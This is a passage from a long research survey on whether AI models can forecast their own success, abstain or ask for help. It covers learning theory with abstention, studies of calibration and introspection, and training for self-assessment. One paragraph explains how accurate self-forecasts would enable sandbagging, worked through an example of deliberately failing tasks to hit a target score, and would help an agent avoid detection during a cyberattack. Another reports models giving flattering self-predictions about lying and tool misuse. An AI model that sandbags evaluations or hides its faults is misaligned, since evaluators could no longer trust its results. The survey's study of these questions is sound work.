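| 2 | Ann, Bob | 2 of 6 | I don't know | No fight | 4 |
| 3 | Ann | 1 of 4 | I don't know | No fight | 3 |
| 4 | Ann, Cat | 1 of 3 | I don't know | No fight | 2 |
| 5 | Bob | 1 of 2 | I don't know | No fight | 1 |
| 6 | Cat | 1 of 1 | Fight | Fight | 1 |

The learner refuses four times, within the limit of five, and on the sixth night correctly predicts a fight without ever having seen one. With 100 regulars, the limit would be 9,899 refusals, tiny compared with the 2¹⁰⁰ groups that could turn up.

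For other classes the number of refusals grows exponentially. Suppose a program runs only if certain of its 20 settings are on, and the learner has to work out which ones matter. All of them do, but the adversary presents only combinations with exactly ten settings on. The program fails every time, but each failure shows only that at least one of the ten settings that were off matters. When the next combination arrives, the ten settings now on may still be the only ones that matter, in which case the program would run. The learner therefore has to refuse all 184,756 such combinations. A learner that was allowed to make mistakes could predict failure whenever it was unsure, and would be wrong at most 21 times.

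Allowing a few mistakes can greatly reduce the number of refusals. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (2016) describes an earlier algorithm that makes at most k mistakes and at most (k + 1)|H|^(1/(k+1)) refusals. For a million hypotheses, the limit falls from 999,999 refusals with no mistakes to 2,000 with one and 300 with two.

Random outcomes make learning slower. A language model may complete a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so a learner would have to estimate the model's probability of success. The KWIK algorithm for estimating the bias of a coin needs ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) observations to get within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. Getting within five percentage points with 95% confidence takes 738 observations. A learner that treated each kind of task as a separate coin would need that many for every kind.

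The guarantee also depends on H containing the correct rule, and nobody can write down a set of rules that is sure to include the one describing which tasks a language model can do. If Ann could not calm Cat on Fridays, all six hypotheses about the bar would be wrong. The learner might then be wrong on the first night, when all six agreed, and it would detect the problem only after deleting every hypothesis. Li, Littman and Walsh leave this case as an open problem. A KWIK learner is also given the right output after every refusal, whereas users seldom supply the answer when a chatbot replies "I don't know".

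### Arbitrary test inputs

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) allows a small share of errors and gives the learner more information. The learner trains on labelled examples from one source, P, and is then tested on yes-or-no questions from any other source, Q, even if an adversary chose them. It can abstain, and it sees the whole batch of test questions, without the answers, before deciding which to answer.

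The learner needs to be able to abstain because the test inputs may be unlike anything in its training data. An example shows why it also needs to see the test inputs in advance. Suppose the right answer is "yes" for numbers inside some unknown interval and "no" for all others, and every training example is a "no". The interval could lie in any gap between neighbouring training examples. If an adversary puts all the test numbers inside the interval, a learner that answers "no" there is always wrong. Without seeing the test numbers, the learner could rule this out only by abstaining in every gap. If it can see 1,000 test numbers, it can abstain in each gap that contains more than ten of them and answer "no" everywhere else. The interval lies in one gap, so at most ten answers can be wrong.

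The researchers' algorithm, Rejectron, applies this idea to any class of classifiers:

1. Train a classifier h that gets every training example right.
2. Search the class for another classifier that also gets every training example right but disagrees with h on many of the test inputs not yet rejected.
3. Abstain wherever the two disagree, and repeat until no classifier disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the test inputs.

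The correct classifier is in the class. If h were wrong on more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, the correct classifier would disagree with it on all of those inputs, so the search could not have ended.

With n labelled training examples and n unlabelled test inputs, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner wrongly answers at most 2ε\* of future inputs from Q and abstains on at most ε\* of inputs from P, where

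ε\* = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n

Here d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the class is by the largest number of inputs to which its classifiers can give every possible combination of labels. For intervals it is 2, because no interval can include the outer two of three numbers and leave out the middle one. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the formula limits errors on Q to 26% and abstentions on P to 13%. With a million examples, the limits are 3.1% and 1.5%. The researchers also prove a lower limit proportional to √(d/n), so no method can do much better for every class. There is no limit on abstentions on Q, and a learner that gets only unfamiliar inputs may have to abstain on all of them.

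A company that runs a language model could get the unlabelled inputs from its records of what people ask, although it would often be deciding in hindsight which answers to withdraw. The other assumptions are harder to satisfy. The learner would have to classify requests by whether the model will succeed, and the right classification must stay the same between training and testing. In the software library example it changes, because a request that succeeded before the renaming fails afterwards. The class must also contain a classifier that is always right. If the best one is wrong at a rate η, the guaranteed total of errors and abstentions cannot fall below a level proportional to √η, so making η a hundred times smaller lowers that level only tenfold. A class rich enough to include an always-correct classifier may make the formula useless. Large neural networks can have a VC dimension in the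 billions, and for d = 1 billion, ε\* stays above 100% until there are more than 200 billion labelled examples.

Later work handles inputs that arrive one at a time. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) introduces a setting in which an adversary inserts any number of inputs into a stream of ordinary ones. Every mistake counts against the learner, but abstaining counts only if the input was ordinary. In *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026) consider a learner in this setting that knows the distribution of ordinary inputs and sees the right answer after every round. Over T inputs, it can make at most d ln(1 + T)/ln(4/3) mistakes while abstaining on no more than two ordinary inputs on average. For intervals and a million inputs, this is at most 96 mistakes.

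Companies do not know the distribution of ordinary requests to a general assistant. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gave the first guarantee that holds without that knowledge for every class with a finite VC dimension, provided the adversary chooses its inputs in advance. Blanchard and colleagues improved the guarantee to about √(dT) mistakes and as many abstentions on ordinary inputs, or roughly 1,400 of each in the same example, ignoring constant factors. They showed that no method can do better in general. These results still require a known class that contains the correct rule.

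### Asking for help before a catastrophe

Even 96 mistakes may be too many if one of them cannot be undone. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that faces T situations in a row. In each one, the agent either chooses an action or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's overall chance of avoiding it is the product of these probabilities. The agent never observes the probabilities and learns only from the mentor. The aim is for the agent's overall chance to approach the mentor's as T grows, while the agent asks for help in a shrinking share of situations.

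Without further restrictions on the mentor's behaviour, an agent that asks for help more and more rarely is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would certainly have avoided it. In the proof, the situations fall into so many separate regions that the agent can ask about only a few of them and has to guess in the rest. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk, but the risks add up. After 10,000 actions with a 0.1% risk each, the chance of having avoided catastrophe is below 0.01%.

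The problem becomes solvable if the mentor's policy, meaning the rule that gives his or her action in each situation, belongs to a known class that an agent could learn when mistakes are harmless. The researchers also assume "local generalization". If π(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, and μ(x, a) is the probability that action a avoids catastrophe there, then

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

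Copying what the mentor did in a similar situation x′ adds a risk of at most L times the distance between x′ and the current situation.

The agent learns a policy from the mentor's answers. It takes the policy's action only if the mentor has chosen the same action in a situation less than ε away. Otherwise it asks the mentor. Learning limits the expected number of disagreements with the mentor to some number R, and the distance check limits the added risk from each one to Lε. The total added risk is therefore at most LεR. If L = 1, ε = 0.001 and R = 20, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is at most two percentage points below the mentor's.

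*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions affect which situations come next, and who must earn rewards as well as stay safe. In the paper's bounds, the share of situations in which the agent asks for help shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The table shows this factor, without constants, for T = one million situations.

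| Dimensions | Share of situations in which the agent asks |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 53% |
| 100 | 93% |

With ten dimensions, the factor would fall to 10% only after 10²² situations, and a large language model's activations have thousands of dimensions. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are weak in high dimensions. Their agent begins with no knowledge, and they suggest that starting it with a set of existing examples could improve the bounds considerably.

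The agent must also measure distances between situations perfectly, which the researchers compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. There must be some way to describe situations so that similar ones carry similar risks, and the distances must reflect it, though the agent doesn't need to know that description. Nobody has checked whether these conditions hold for requests to a language model. "Delete the files in the old backup folder" and "Delete the old files in the backup folder" use nearly the same words, but the first could destroy recent work that the second would leave alone. A measure that treated the two as close could let the agent act when it should ask.

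The mentor has to answer every time the agent asks, before the agent acts. The mentor does not need to be perfect, but the agent is only guaranteed to be nearly as safe as the mentor. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no one can do a job with almost no risk, it may be better not to use an agent for it. A surgeon supervising a surgical robot could plausibly be the mentor. A general assistant gets requests from every field, so it would need many mentors, and for some requests no person knows the right action either.

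## How well models forecast their own success

An agent can ask for help at the right moment only if it recognises that it is likely to fail. The simplest way to test this is to ask it for a success forecast, its estimate of the probability that it will complete a given task. Researchers have collected these forecasts before, during and after the work. Later forecasts can draw on more evidence but save less effort.

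### Before the work starts

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark, and separately had them attempt the tasks. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning because a model might otherwise solve the task before giving its forecast.

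Every model was overconfident, though most did better than chance at ranking the tasks by likelihood of success, as measured by AUROC. More capable models were not generally less overconfident or better at ranking. The Claude family was a partial exception, since overconfidence fell with each more capable Claude model and AUROC tended to rise. Even so, most Claude models ranked the tasks worse than several Llama and GPT models did.

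*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) collected forecasts from three models on longer tasks, in which an agent types commands into a terminal to configure systems, process data or repair software. The models made their forecasts from the task description alone. GLM-5.2 is one of the strongest open models at such work, and the other two are small, with nine billion parameters each.

| Model | Success rate, easier set | Overconfidence, easier set | Overconfidence, harder set | Brier score, easier set |
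|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.40 |

Always forecasting a model's average success rate, p, gives a Brier score of p(1 − p). For these three models, that score is about 0.20, 0.25 and 0.24, so this constant forecast would have beaten each model's own forecasts, though GLM's only narrowly.

The forecasts were somewhat informative. Qwen's success rate was 20 percentage points lower on the harder set, and its average forecast was about 17 points lower, so its forecasts reflected the added difficulty. On one task, Qwen forecast 18% and succeeded in one of 32 attempts, while GLM forecast 96% and succeeded in 29. But on another task, both models forecast 88%, and GLM succeeded 26 times while Qwen never succeeded.

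### Nine contracts

An inflated forecast does harm only if the model acts on it. To test whether models do, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine work contracts in a row, each for one BigCodeBench task. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 if it succeeded and lost $1 if it failed, and declining cost nothing. They picked the tasks so that each had a 50% chance of being one the model could solve. They ran 512 of these sequences and kept the earlier offers, decisions and results in the model's context.

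If a model accepts a share t of the contracts it can fulfil and a share f of those it cannot, its expected profit per contract in dollars is

0.5t − 0.5f = (t − f)/2.

The table applies this to several ways of choosing. The "lenient" and "strict" rows describe the same imaginary model with two cut-offs. Its forecasts have an AUROC of about 0.71.

| Choice | Solvable tasks accepted | Unsolvable tasks accepted | All tasks accepted | Profit per contract |
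|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 100% | 100% | 100% | $0 |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | $0 |
| Lenient cut-off | 98% | 90% | 94% | $0.04 |
| Strict cut-off | 65% | 35% | 50% | $0.15 |
| Perfect selection | 100% | 0% | 50% | $0.50 |

The imaginary model nearly quadruples its profit without getting any better at telling which tasks it can do. Something similar happened in the experiment. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profit rose although its AUROC did not. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also learned to earn much more, again mainly by declining more often, and they got little better at predicting which tasks they could do. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its acceptance rate, and its profit stayed near zero.

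No model fully corrected its forecasts. After eight contracts, all of them still predicted an average success rate above 50%, although the results available to them showed that about half of their attempts had failed.

Barkan and colleagues nevertheless found that the models' decisions were roughly rational given those forecasts. Under the abstention rule with k = 1, a model should accept a contract if its chance of success is above 50%. A model that forecasts an 80% chance expects to earn 60 cents and is right to accept. If the true chance is 50%, it earns nothing on average because its forecast was too high.

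Most of the larger models were also risk-averse, accepting tasks only when they forecast better than even odds of success. This explains how a small change in forecasts could cause a large change in behaviour. If a model accepts only tasks to which it gives at least a 75% chance of success, lowering its typical forecast from 80% to 70% turns most of its acceptances into refusals.

The evidence for rationality is a little weaker than it seems, because the researchers inferred each model's attitude to risk from the same decisions they were checking. Many patterns of choice can look consistent if the assumed attitude to risk is flexible enough. But the stated forecasts predicted the decisions well, which suggests they are connected to whatever guides the model's choices. On this evidence, developers would gain more from correcting the forecasts than from teaching models how to weigh gains and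 losses.

Better forecasts would also make some harmful behaviour more effective. An agent told to carry out a cyberattack risks detection whenever it fails, so it benefits from knowing when not to try. Sandbagging, or deliberately scoring below its ability on a test, also depends on good forecasts. A model aiming for 50% on a 100-task test might fail 50 tasks on purpose and attempt the 50 it is most confident it can solve. If it solves only 30 of those, it scores 30%. Barkan and colleagues expect current models to miss their target by enough for evaluators to notice.

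### During the work and after it

Most of the ten models that Barkan and colleagues tested did not forecast their success better after seeing the files and trying something, though the researchers had expected them to. The models worked on 499 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified and gave a new forecast after every tool call. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten, became substantially less overconfident. Only four models had a significantly higher AUROC after submission than after the first tool call.

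The Sonnet models' forecasts got better at separating successes from failures partway through, then became worse than they had been at the start. Confidence rose quickly on tasks the models went on to solve and slowly on tasks they went on to fail, but confidence on the failed tasks eventually caught up. Reasoning models did no better than the others, so a lack of reasoning is probably not the main cause of the poor forecasts in the first two experiments.

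In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had one agent repair software and a second agent, built on the same model, estimate the chance of success. The 100 tasks came from SWE-bench Pro, where repairs involve 107 lines across four files on average. The forecasting agent could read files but not run code. It saw only the task and the original software before the work, the steps taken so far during the work, and the finished repair afterwards.

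| Model | Forecast at 25% of steps | At 50% | At 75% | After the work | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 22% |

All three average forecasts fell as the work went on, then rose once the agent saw a finished repair. Opus 4.5 went from too pessimistic to far too optimistic. The instructions for the mid-task forecasts told the agent to consider whether there were signs of confusion, which may partly explain the low forecasts at that stage. The level of a forecast evidently depends a great deal on what the model sees and how the question is worded.

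The drop in confidence was also a poor predictor of the outcome. Average forecasts for successful and failed attempts stayed within five percentage points of each other. Opus 4.5's confidence fell slightly more on successful attempts (46 points) than on failed ones (38 points), so a rule that stopped the agent when its confidence dropped would have stopped good attempts at least as often as bad ones.

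The next table gives the AUROC at each stage.

| Model | Before | At 25% | At 50% | At 75% | After | After, looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.57 |

All three models predicted their success slightly better before the work than after it, even though they had strictly more information afterward. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing a finished repair leads a model to focus on how plausible the repair looks rather than how hard the task is. In one case, the forecasting agent estimated a 45% chance of success before the work because the repair depended on an exact setting name that the agent could not look up. After seeing a tidy repair, the agent raised its estimate to 82%, but the repair failed.

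With only 100 tasks, however, this difference could easily be chance. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.2 Codex runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it. For Opus 4.5, the intervals are 0.49 to 0.78 and 0.42 to 0.67. These ranges include both pure guessing and a moderately useful forecast, and halving them would take about 400 tasks. The evidence for overconfidence is much stronger, because forecasts made after the work exceeded actual success by 34 to 55 points, a gap far too large for chance.

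### Newer models in a simulated home

*EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight more recent models with reasoning set to high. Each model controlled a body in a simulated home and attempted 100 tasks, from waving a hand to tasks with several goals, such as eating some bread and then lying down. In about half of the runs, the simulator secretly interfered at least once, for example by making the model drop what it was holding.

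At each stage, the model listed the task requirements it expected to meet by the end or, after finishing, those it thought it had met. It also gave the probability that this list was exactly right. The models usually predicted complete success, so this probability is close to a success forecast but not identical. The table gives the AUROC for this probability.

| Model | Before | During | After |
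|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

These figures are much better than those for the coding agents. Newer models may be better forecasters, but success on these tasks is also easier to predict. The instructions show that waving is easier than a job with several goals, whereas 100 hard software repairs may look about equally hard. An agent in a room can also see whether the bread is still there, while a coding agent cannot see the tests its repair must pass.

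The models were still overconfident. Before starting, they generally predicted that they would complete nearly everything. Their forecasts moved closer to the true result as they worked, but remained too high at the end. When a model changed its list of predictions during a task, the new list was 36 to 59 percentage points more likely to be right, depending on the model. But models left their lists unchanged in 87.5% of cases, and in nine in ten of those they had predicted complete success.

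Some of the overconfidence came from mistakes about what had already happened. Late in a task, the models overestimated how much they had completed by 11 to 22 percentage points. In one run, the simulator made the agent drop its bread. The model saw an empty hand and concluded that it had eaten the bread, although its hunger had not changed and the bread was visible on the floor. When a model wrongly reported progress and revised its forecast at the same time, its estimate of final completion rose by 31 points on average and its forecasts became 27 points less accurate.

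Yang and colleagues could reduce the calibration error for every model by rescaling its stated probabilities to fit past results. Rescaling makes an informative score easier to use, but it doesn't help a model detect the bread on the floor.

### Asking for bugs

Changing the wording of the request can also reduce overconfidence. Kaddour and colleagues told some of the agents reviewing finished repairs to look for bugs before estimating the probability that the repair would work. In one task, a one-line change that added a missing field to a search failed. A standard reviewer had given it an 85% chance of success. The reviewer told to look for bugs noticed that a later part of the program would drop the field again, and gave it 25%.

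Across the 100 tasks, this wording reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2 Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Opus 4.5. It also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52. A user who accepted every repair with a forecast of at least 70% would have accepted 72% of the failed repairs with standard reviews and 45% with bug-finding reviews.

Lower forecasts improve calibration whenever a model is overconfident, even if the reviewer has found nothing wrong. Kaddour and colleagues checked whether forecasts fell further for failed repairs than for successful ones. For GPT-5.2 Codex the drops were nearly equal (12 points compared with 11), so the new wording only made the model more pessimistic. Rescaling the standard forecasts to fit past results would have taken less computation and lowered the calibration error to 0.01. But because the standard forecasts hardly separated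 successes from failures, most of the rescaled ones must have been close to the average success rate of 35%, much like those of the flat forecaster.

For the other two models, forecasts fell more on failures than on successes, by 16 points versus 8 for Opus 4.5 and 18 versus 5 for Gemini 3 Pro. That would be an improvement in judgement, but neither difference was statistically significant.

### Whether a model knows itself better than an outsider does

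Asking a model about its own chances is particularly useful if it has privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outsider could not get from the same text. A good forecast alone does not show that a model has such access, since anyone can predict that it will probably get a simple sum right.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) propose two conditions for a convincing test of introspection. It must be impossible to pass using only the input, and passing must require the model to represent its own internal state as well as do the task. They then re-examine an experiment in which models predicted labels derived from their own internal activity. Classifiers that saw only the input did as well as the models, so the original result did not show that the models had privileged access to their internal states.

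In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) compared models' predictions of their own behavior with an outside model's predictions. They measured how often twelve models (some of them the same model with reasoning on and off) showed behaviors such as abandoning a correct answer when a user objected, under different conditions. Each model then predicted its own rates. In one version of the test, it first saw its own record under other conditions. Claude Sonnet 4, the outside model in every comparison, saw the same record and predicted the same rates.

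The outsider's predictions had an average correlation of 0.28 with the measured rates, compared with 0.19 for the models' predictions about themselves. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.02 to 0.19, so the outsider's advantage may be small, but there is no sign that the models predicted their own rates better than the outsider did.

Most of the evaluations covered behaviour such as bias, lying and misuse of tools, where a model may under-report its faults. In the only one about competence, models predicted how well they would do in different academic subjects. The table shows that evaluation separately.

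| Basis for the prediction | All evaluations | Competence only |
|---|---|---|
| Model on itself, given its own record | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Outside model, given the same record | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Model on itself, given the exact questions | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Model on "capable AI agents in general", given the questions | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Average of what other models predict about themselves | 0.35 | 0.62 |
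| Other models' actual results | 0.53 | 0.83 |

Asking a model about AI agents in general predicted its behaviour about as well as asking it about itself. The average of other models' self-predictions matched a model's behaviour better than its own self-prediction did, though averaging gives an advantage by reducing noise. Without averaging, models' predictions correlated almost as strongly with other models' behaviour (0.25) as with their own (0.27). Asking about "you" mainly made the answers more flattering, lowering the predicted rates of harmful behaviour and raising the predicted scores on competence.

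Models mostly do badly in the same subjects. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation in competence was specific to one model, so the best predictor of a model's performance in a subject was how other models had done in it. Self-knowledge could probably help more in forecasting single tasks than whole subjects. For example, GLM-5.2 usually solved the terminal task that Qwen3.5-9B never solved. But Qwen's forecast of 88% for that task shows that it lacked this self-knowledge.

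A stronger model can also judge finished work better than the model that did it. Suvarna and colleagues had Qwen attempt each task 32 times, then asked models to pick the attempt most likely to have succeeded. Qwen's picks succeeded 54% of the time and GLM's 65%, compared with 42% for random picks and 85% for a perfect judge.

Asking another model of similar strength may help less if it makes the same mistakes. Kaddour and colleagues asked three models to predict, before the work began, whether a repair would succeed. All three agreed in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Favouritism does not explain the optimism, because GPT-5.2 Codex and Gemini 3 Pro were both overconfident whichever model had made the repair. GPT rated its own repairs 23 points higher than those of another company's model, but Gemini rated GPT's repairs 19 points higher than its own.

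Some of the best evidence that models use private information comes from tests where they make choices instead of stating percentages. In the Delegate Game, described in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) and *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, a model can answer each question itself or pass it to a teammate, and tries to maximise the number the team gets right. The researchers first test which questions the model can answer, then correlate those results with its choices to answer or delegate. A correlation of 1 would mean that the model delegated exactly the questions it gets wrong.

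Most of the models scored above zero, and the highest score was 0.32. If a model knew half of the answers and delegated half of the questions, a score of 0.32 would mean that it made the right choice 66% of the time. Several models' choices still tracked their own knowledge after the researchers controlled for cues such as question length, although other cues may remain. This fits the finding that probes can sometimes predict a model's success better from its internal activity than from the question, though models seem to use only a little of that information.

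Models can also misjudge simple facts about their own behaviour. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) describes a school mathematics problem that GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both solved. When the researchers added a short misleading statement, GPT-5.5 changed its answer in nine of ten trials and Gemini in all ten. When shown both versions and asked whether the statement would change their answer, both models said it would not. Training can improve such forecasts, but Zeng and colleagues doubt that the gains come from models having privileged access to their own workings.

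Researchers have not settled whether models can observe their own states at all. Shiller (2026) reviewed a year of experiments in *LLM Introspection*, in which researchers insert a concept into a model's internal activity and ask the model whether it notices anything. He calls the results "fairly messy" and finds that other explanations account for much of the apparent introspection in open models. The most capable models are harder to judge because only their developers can run such experiments on them.

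### Underestimating general ability

Models that overrate their chances on single tasks can still underrate their overall ability. Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don’t know who they are*, asked recent models to estimate their scores on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Their estimates were too low. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the two models at the top of the index, estimated about the same score for itself as the much smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 did.

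Models also could not identify their own version without being told. Their estimates barely changed when Variengien let them search the web and run code to test their abilities. Most of the change came from working out when their training data ended and inferring that they were a newer model than they had assumed. These were quick experiments, but the results fit Blandfort and Pawar's view that models describe themselves based on text about AI assistants in their training data, and much of that text is about older, weaker ones.

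A model can underestimate its general ability and still be overconfident on single tasks, because it uses different evidence to judge each. Suppose an agent completes 35% of a set of hard repairs, but believes it is an older model that would complete 20%. If someone asks how capable it is, its answer will be too low. If someone asks about one particular repair, it reads the report, thinks of a plausible fix and answers 73%. If its forecasts for the whole set average 73%, they are more than three times as high as the 20% implied by its view of its general ability, and it can give both answers without comparing them.

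A plausible plan is weak evidence that a model will complete a task with many steps. If each of 40 steps has a 97% chance of going right and any error makes the task fail, the model will succeed only about 30% of the time. A model that judges each step separately may overestimate its chance of completing the whole task.

Newer models have probably not simply switched from overconfidence to underconfidence, because Haiku 5.5 was also among the overconfident models in the simulated home. A high position on the index does not guarantee success at a particular job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard the organisation expects of its employees.

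Models can underrate themselves on narrow questions too. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) tested models on dated facts about the US economy, such as past share prices and interest-rate decisions. GPT-5 got 76% of them right but claimed to know only 38%. Of the facts it said it did not know, it got 61% right. If these percentages all refer to the same set of facts, nearly everything it claimed to know was correct. A user who accepted only the answers it claimed to know would have made few errors but discarded half of the right answers. It would therefore be a mistake to lower every model's self-assessment by a fixed amount, because the size and even the direction of the error depend on the question.

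### Compared with people

People also misjudge their own performance, and on short questions models seem to be no worse. Barkan and colleagues describe a study by Trent Cash and colleagues, *Quantifying uncert-AInty* (2025), which asked people and language models to predict how well they would do at trivia and at interpreting hand-drawn pictures, and then to judge how well they had done. The models' judgements were typically at least as accurate as people's. The models' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones was also similar to what Barkan and colleagues measured on coding tasks.

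Many of the models in that study were more overconfident after answering than before, much as the Sonnet models became more overconfident during software repairs. Chenjun Xu and colleagues found the same pattern with multiple-choice questions. They also found that task difficulty affects models' calibration less than people's.

Comparing models with people is harder on long tasks. Barkan and colleagues did not collect human forecasts for their software repairs, because paying programmers to attempt the repairs would have cost too much. The average person may also be too easy a standard. Most people are poorly calibrated, and someone deciding whether to trust an agent with hours of work would want to know how its forecasts compare with those of the small minority who are quite well calibrated.

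## Training models to recognise their limits

Untrained models usually overestimate their chances of success and are only moderately good at telling which tasks they will fail. Researchers have tried to correct this by training models on their own results. The basic recipe has three steps:

1. The model attempts each training question several times, and a program checks the answers.
2. The researchers label the question solvable or unsolvable, depending on how many attempts succeeded.
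3. The model learns to predict the label from the question alone, before answering.

Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, used this method to train six open models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to choose between solving a question themselves and delegating it to a stronger model. Each label came from five attempts at the question. A mathematics question counted as solvable if at least one answer was right. Science questions required three right answers because they were multiple-choice, so a single right answer could easily be luck.

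The two rules set very different standards. If a model has probability p of succeeding on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in five is 1 − (1 − p)⁵, which passes 50% when p is about 13%. Under the three-of-five rule, p must be above 50% for the chance of meeting it to pass 50%. A "solvable" mathematics question may therefore be one that the model usually gets wrong, which is a poor standard for a user who will see only one answer. However, training worked about equally well when the researchers required three right answers in mathematics too.

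### Training the judge changes the solver

The labels describe the model before training, but training also changes the weights the model uses to solve problems, so the labels can become outdated. Suppose a model can solve 80 of 100 questions and learns to accept exactly those 80, but the training leaves it able to solve only 30. It will still accept the 80 and fail at least 50 of them.

To check for this, Yang and colleagues had every trained model attempt the test questions five more times, and compared its decisions with labels based on the new attempts. Their main measure was macro F1. Each of the two decisions, solving and delegating, gets a score

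F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For each decision, accepting or delegating, precision is the share of the model's decisions of that kind that were correct, and recall is the share of the questions calling for that decision that received it. F1 combines precision and recall, and macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for accepting and delegating. If 80% of the questions are solvable, a model that accepts everything is right 80% of the time, but its macro F1 is only 0.44 because its F1 for delegating is zero.

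The researchers compared reinforcement learning with three kinds of supervised training, in which a model learns to reproduce a text it is given. In the simplest kind, the text was just the label. In the other two, the label followed an explanation written by either the model itself or a much larger one. With reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own explanation and decision, and received +1 if the decision matched the label and −1 if it did not. The table shows averages over the six models. "Ability kept" is accuracy at solving the problems after training, as a percentage of accuracy before.

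| Training | Macro F1, mathematics | Ability kept, mathematics | Macro F1, science | Ability kept, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 100% | 0.48 | 100% |
| Supervised, label only | 0.48 | 34% | 0.39 | 20% |
| Supervised, own explanation | 0.71 | 88% | 0.61 | 88% |
| Supervised, larger model's explanation | 0.71 | 91% | 0.62 | 83% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.82 | 101% | 0.64 | 102% |

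For the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, reinforcement learning raised macro F1 on mathematics from 0.53 to 0.80 with almost no loss of ability. Training on labels alone left the same model with about a tenth of its ability. Qwen3-4B shows how this happens. During label-only training on science questions, its accuracy collapsed, and its decisions matched the new labels less and less because it was learning to match the original labels, which described its ability before training.

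On science questions, reinforcement learning was only slightly better than supervised training with explanations, and for the largest model it was slightly worse. It also needed a preliminary stage. The method generates sixteen responses to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average, so the model learns nothing from a question if all sixteen responses make the same decision. Untrained Qwen3 models chose to solve almost every question, so training began with the few on which the decisions varied. Without that stage, Qwen3-8B still chose to solve 484 of the 490 mathematics questions in the test.

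Reinforcement learning used much smaller updates than the supervised methods and penalised changes from the original model, which might explain why it did so little damage. The researchers therefore gave two models supervised training with similar protections. One version, LoRA, trains a small set of added weights without changing the original ones. It kept at least 99% of the models' ability, but its macro F1 was only 0.51 to 0.73, compared with 0.66 to 0.85 for reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning must have some advantage besides preserving ability.

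A model's average could stay the same even if the set of questions it can solve changes. After reinforcement learning, 4.5% of the solvability labels in mathematics and programming differed from those before training. Relabelling an unchanged model would change about 5.4% of them by chance, so there is no sign that the set of solvable questions changed.

### What the trained models recognise

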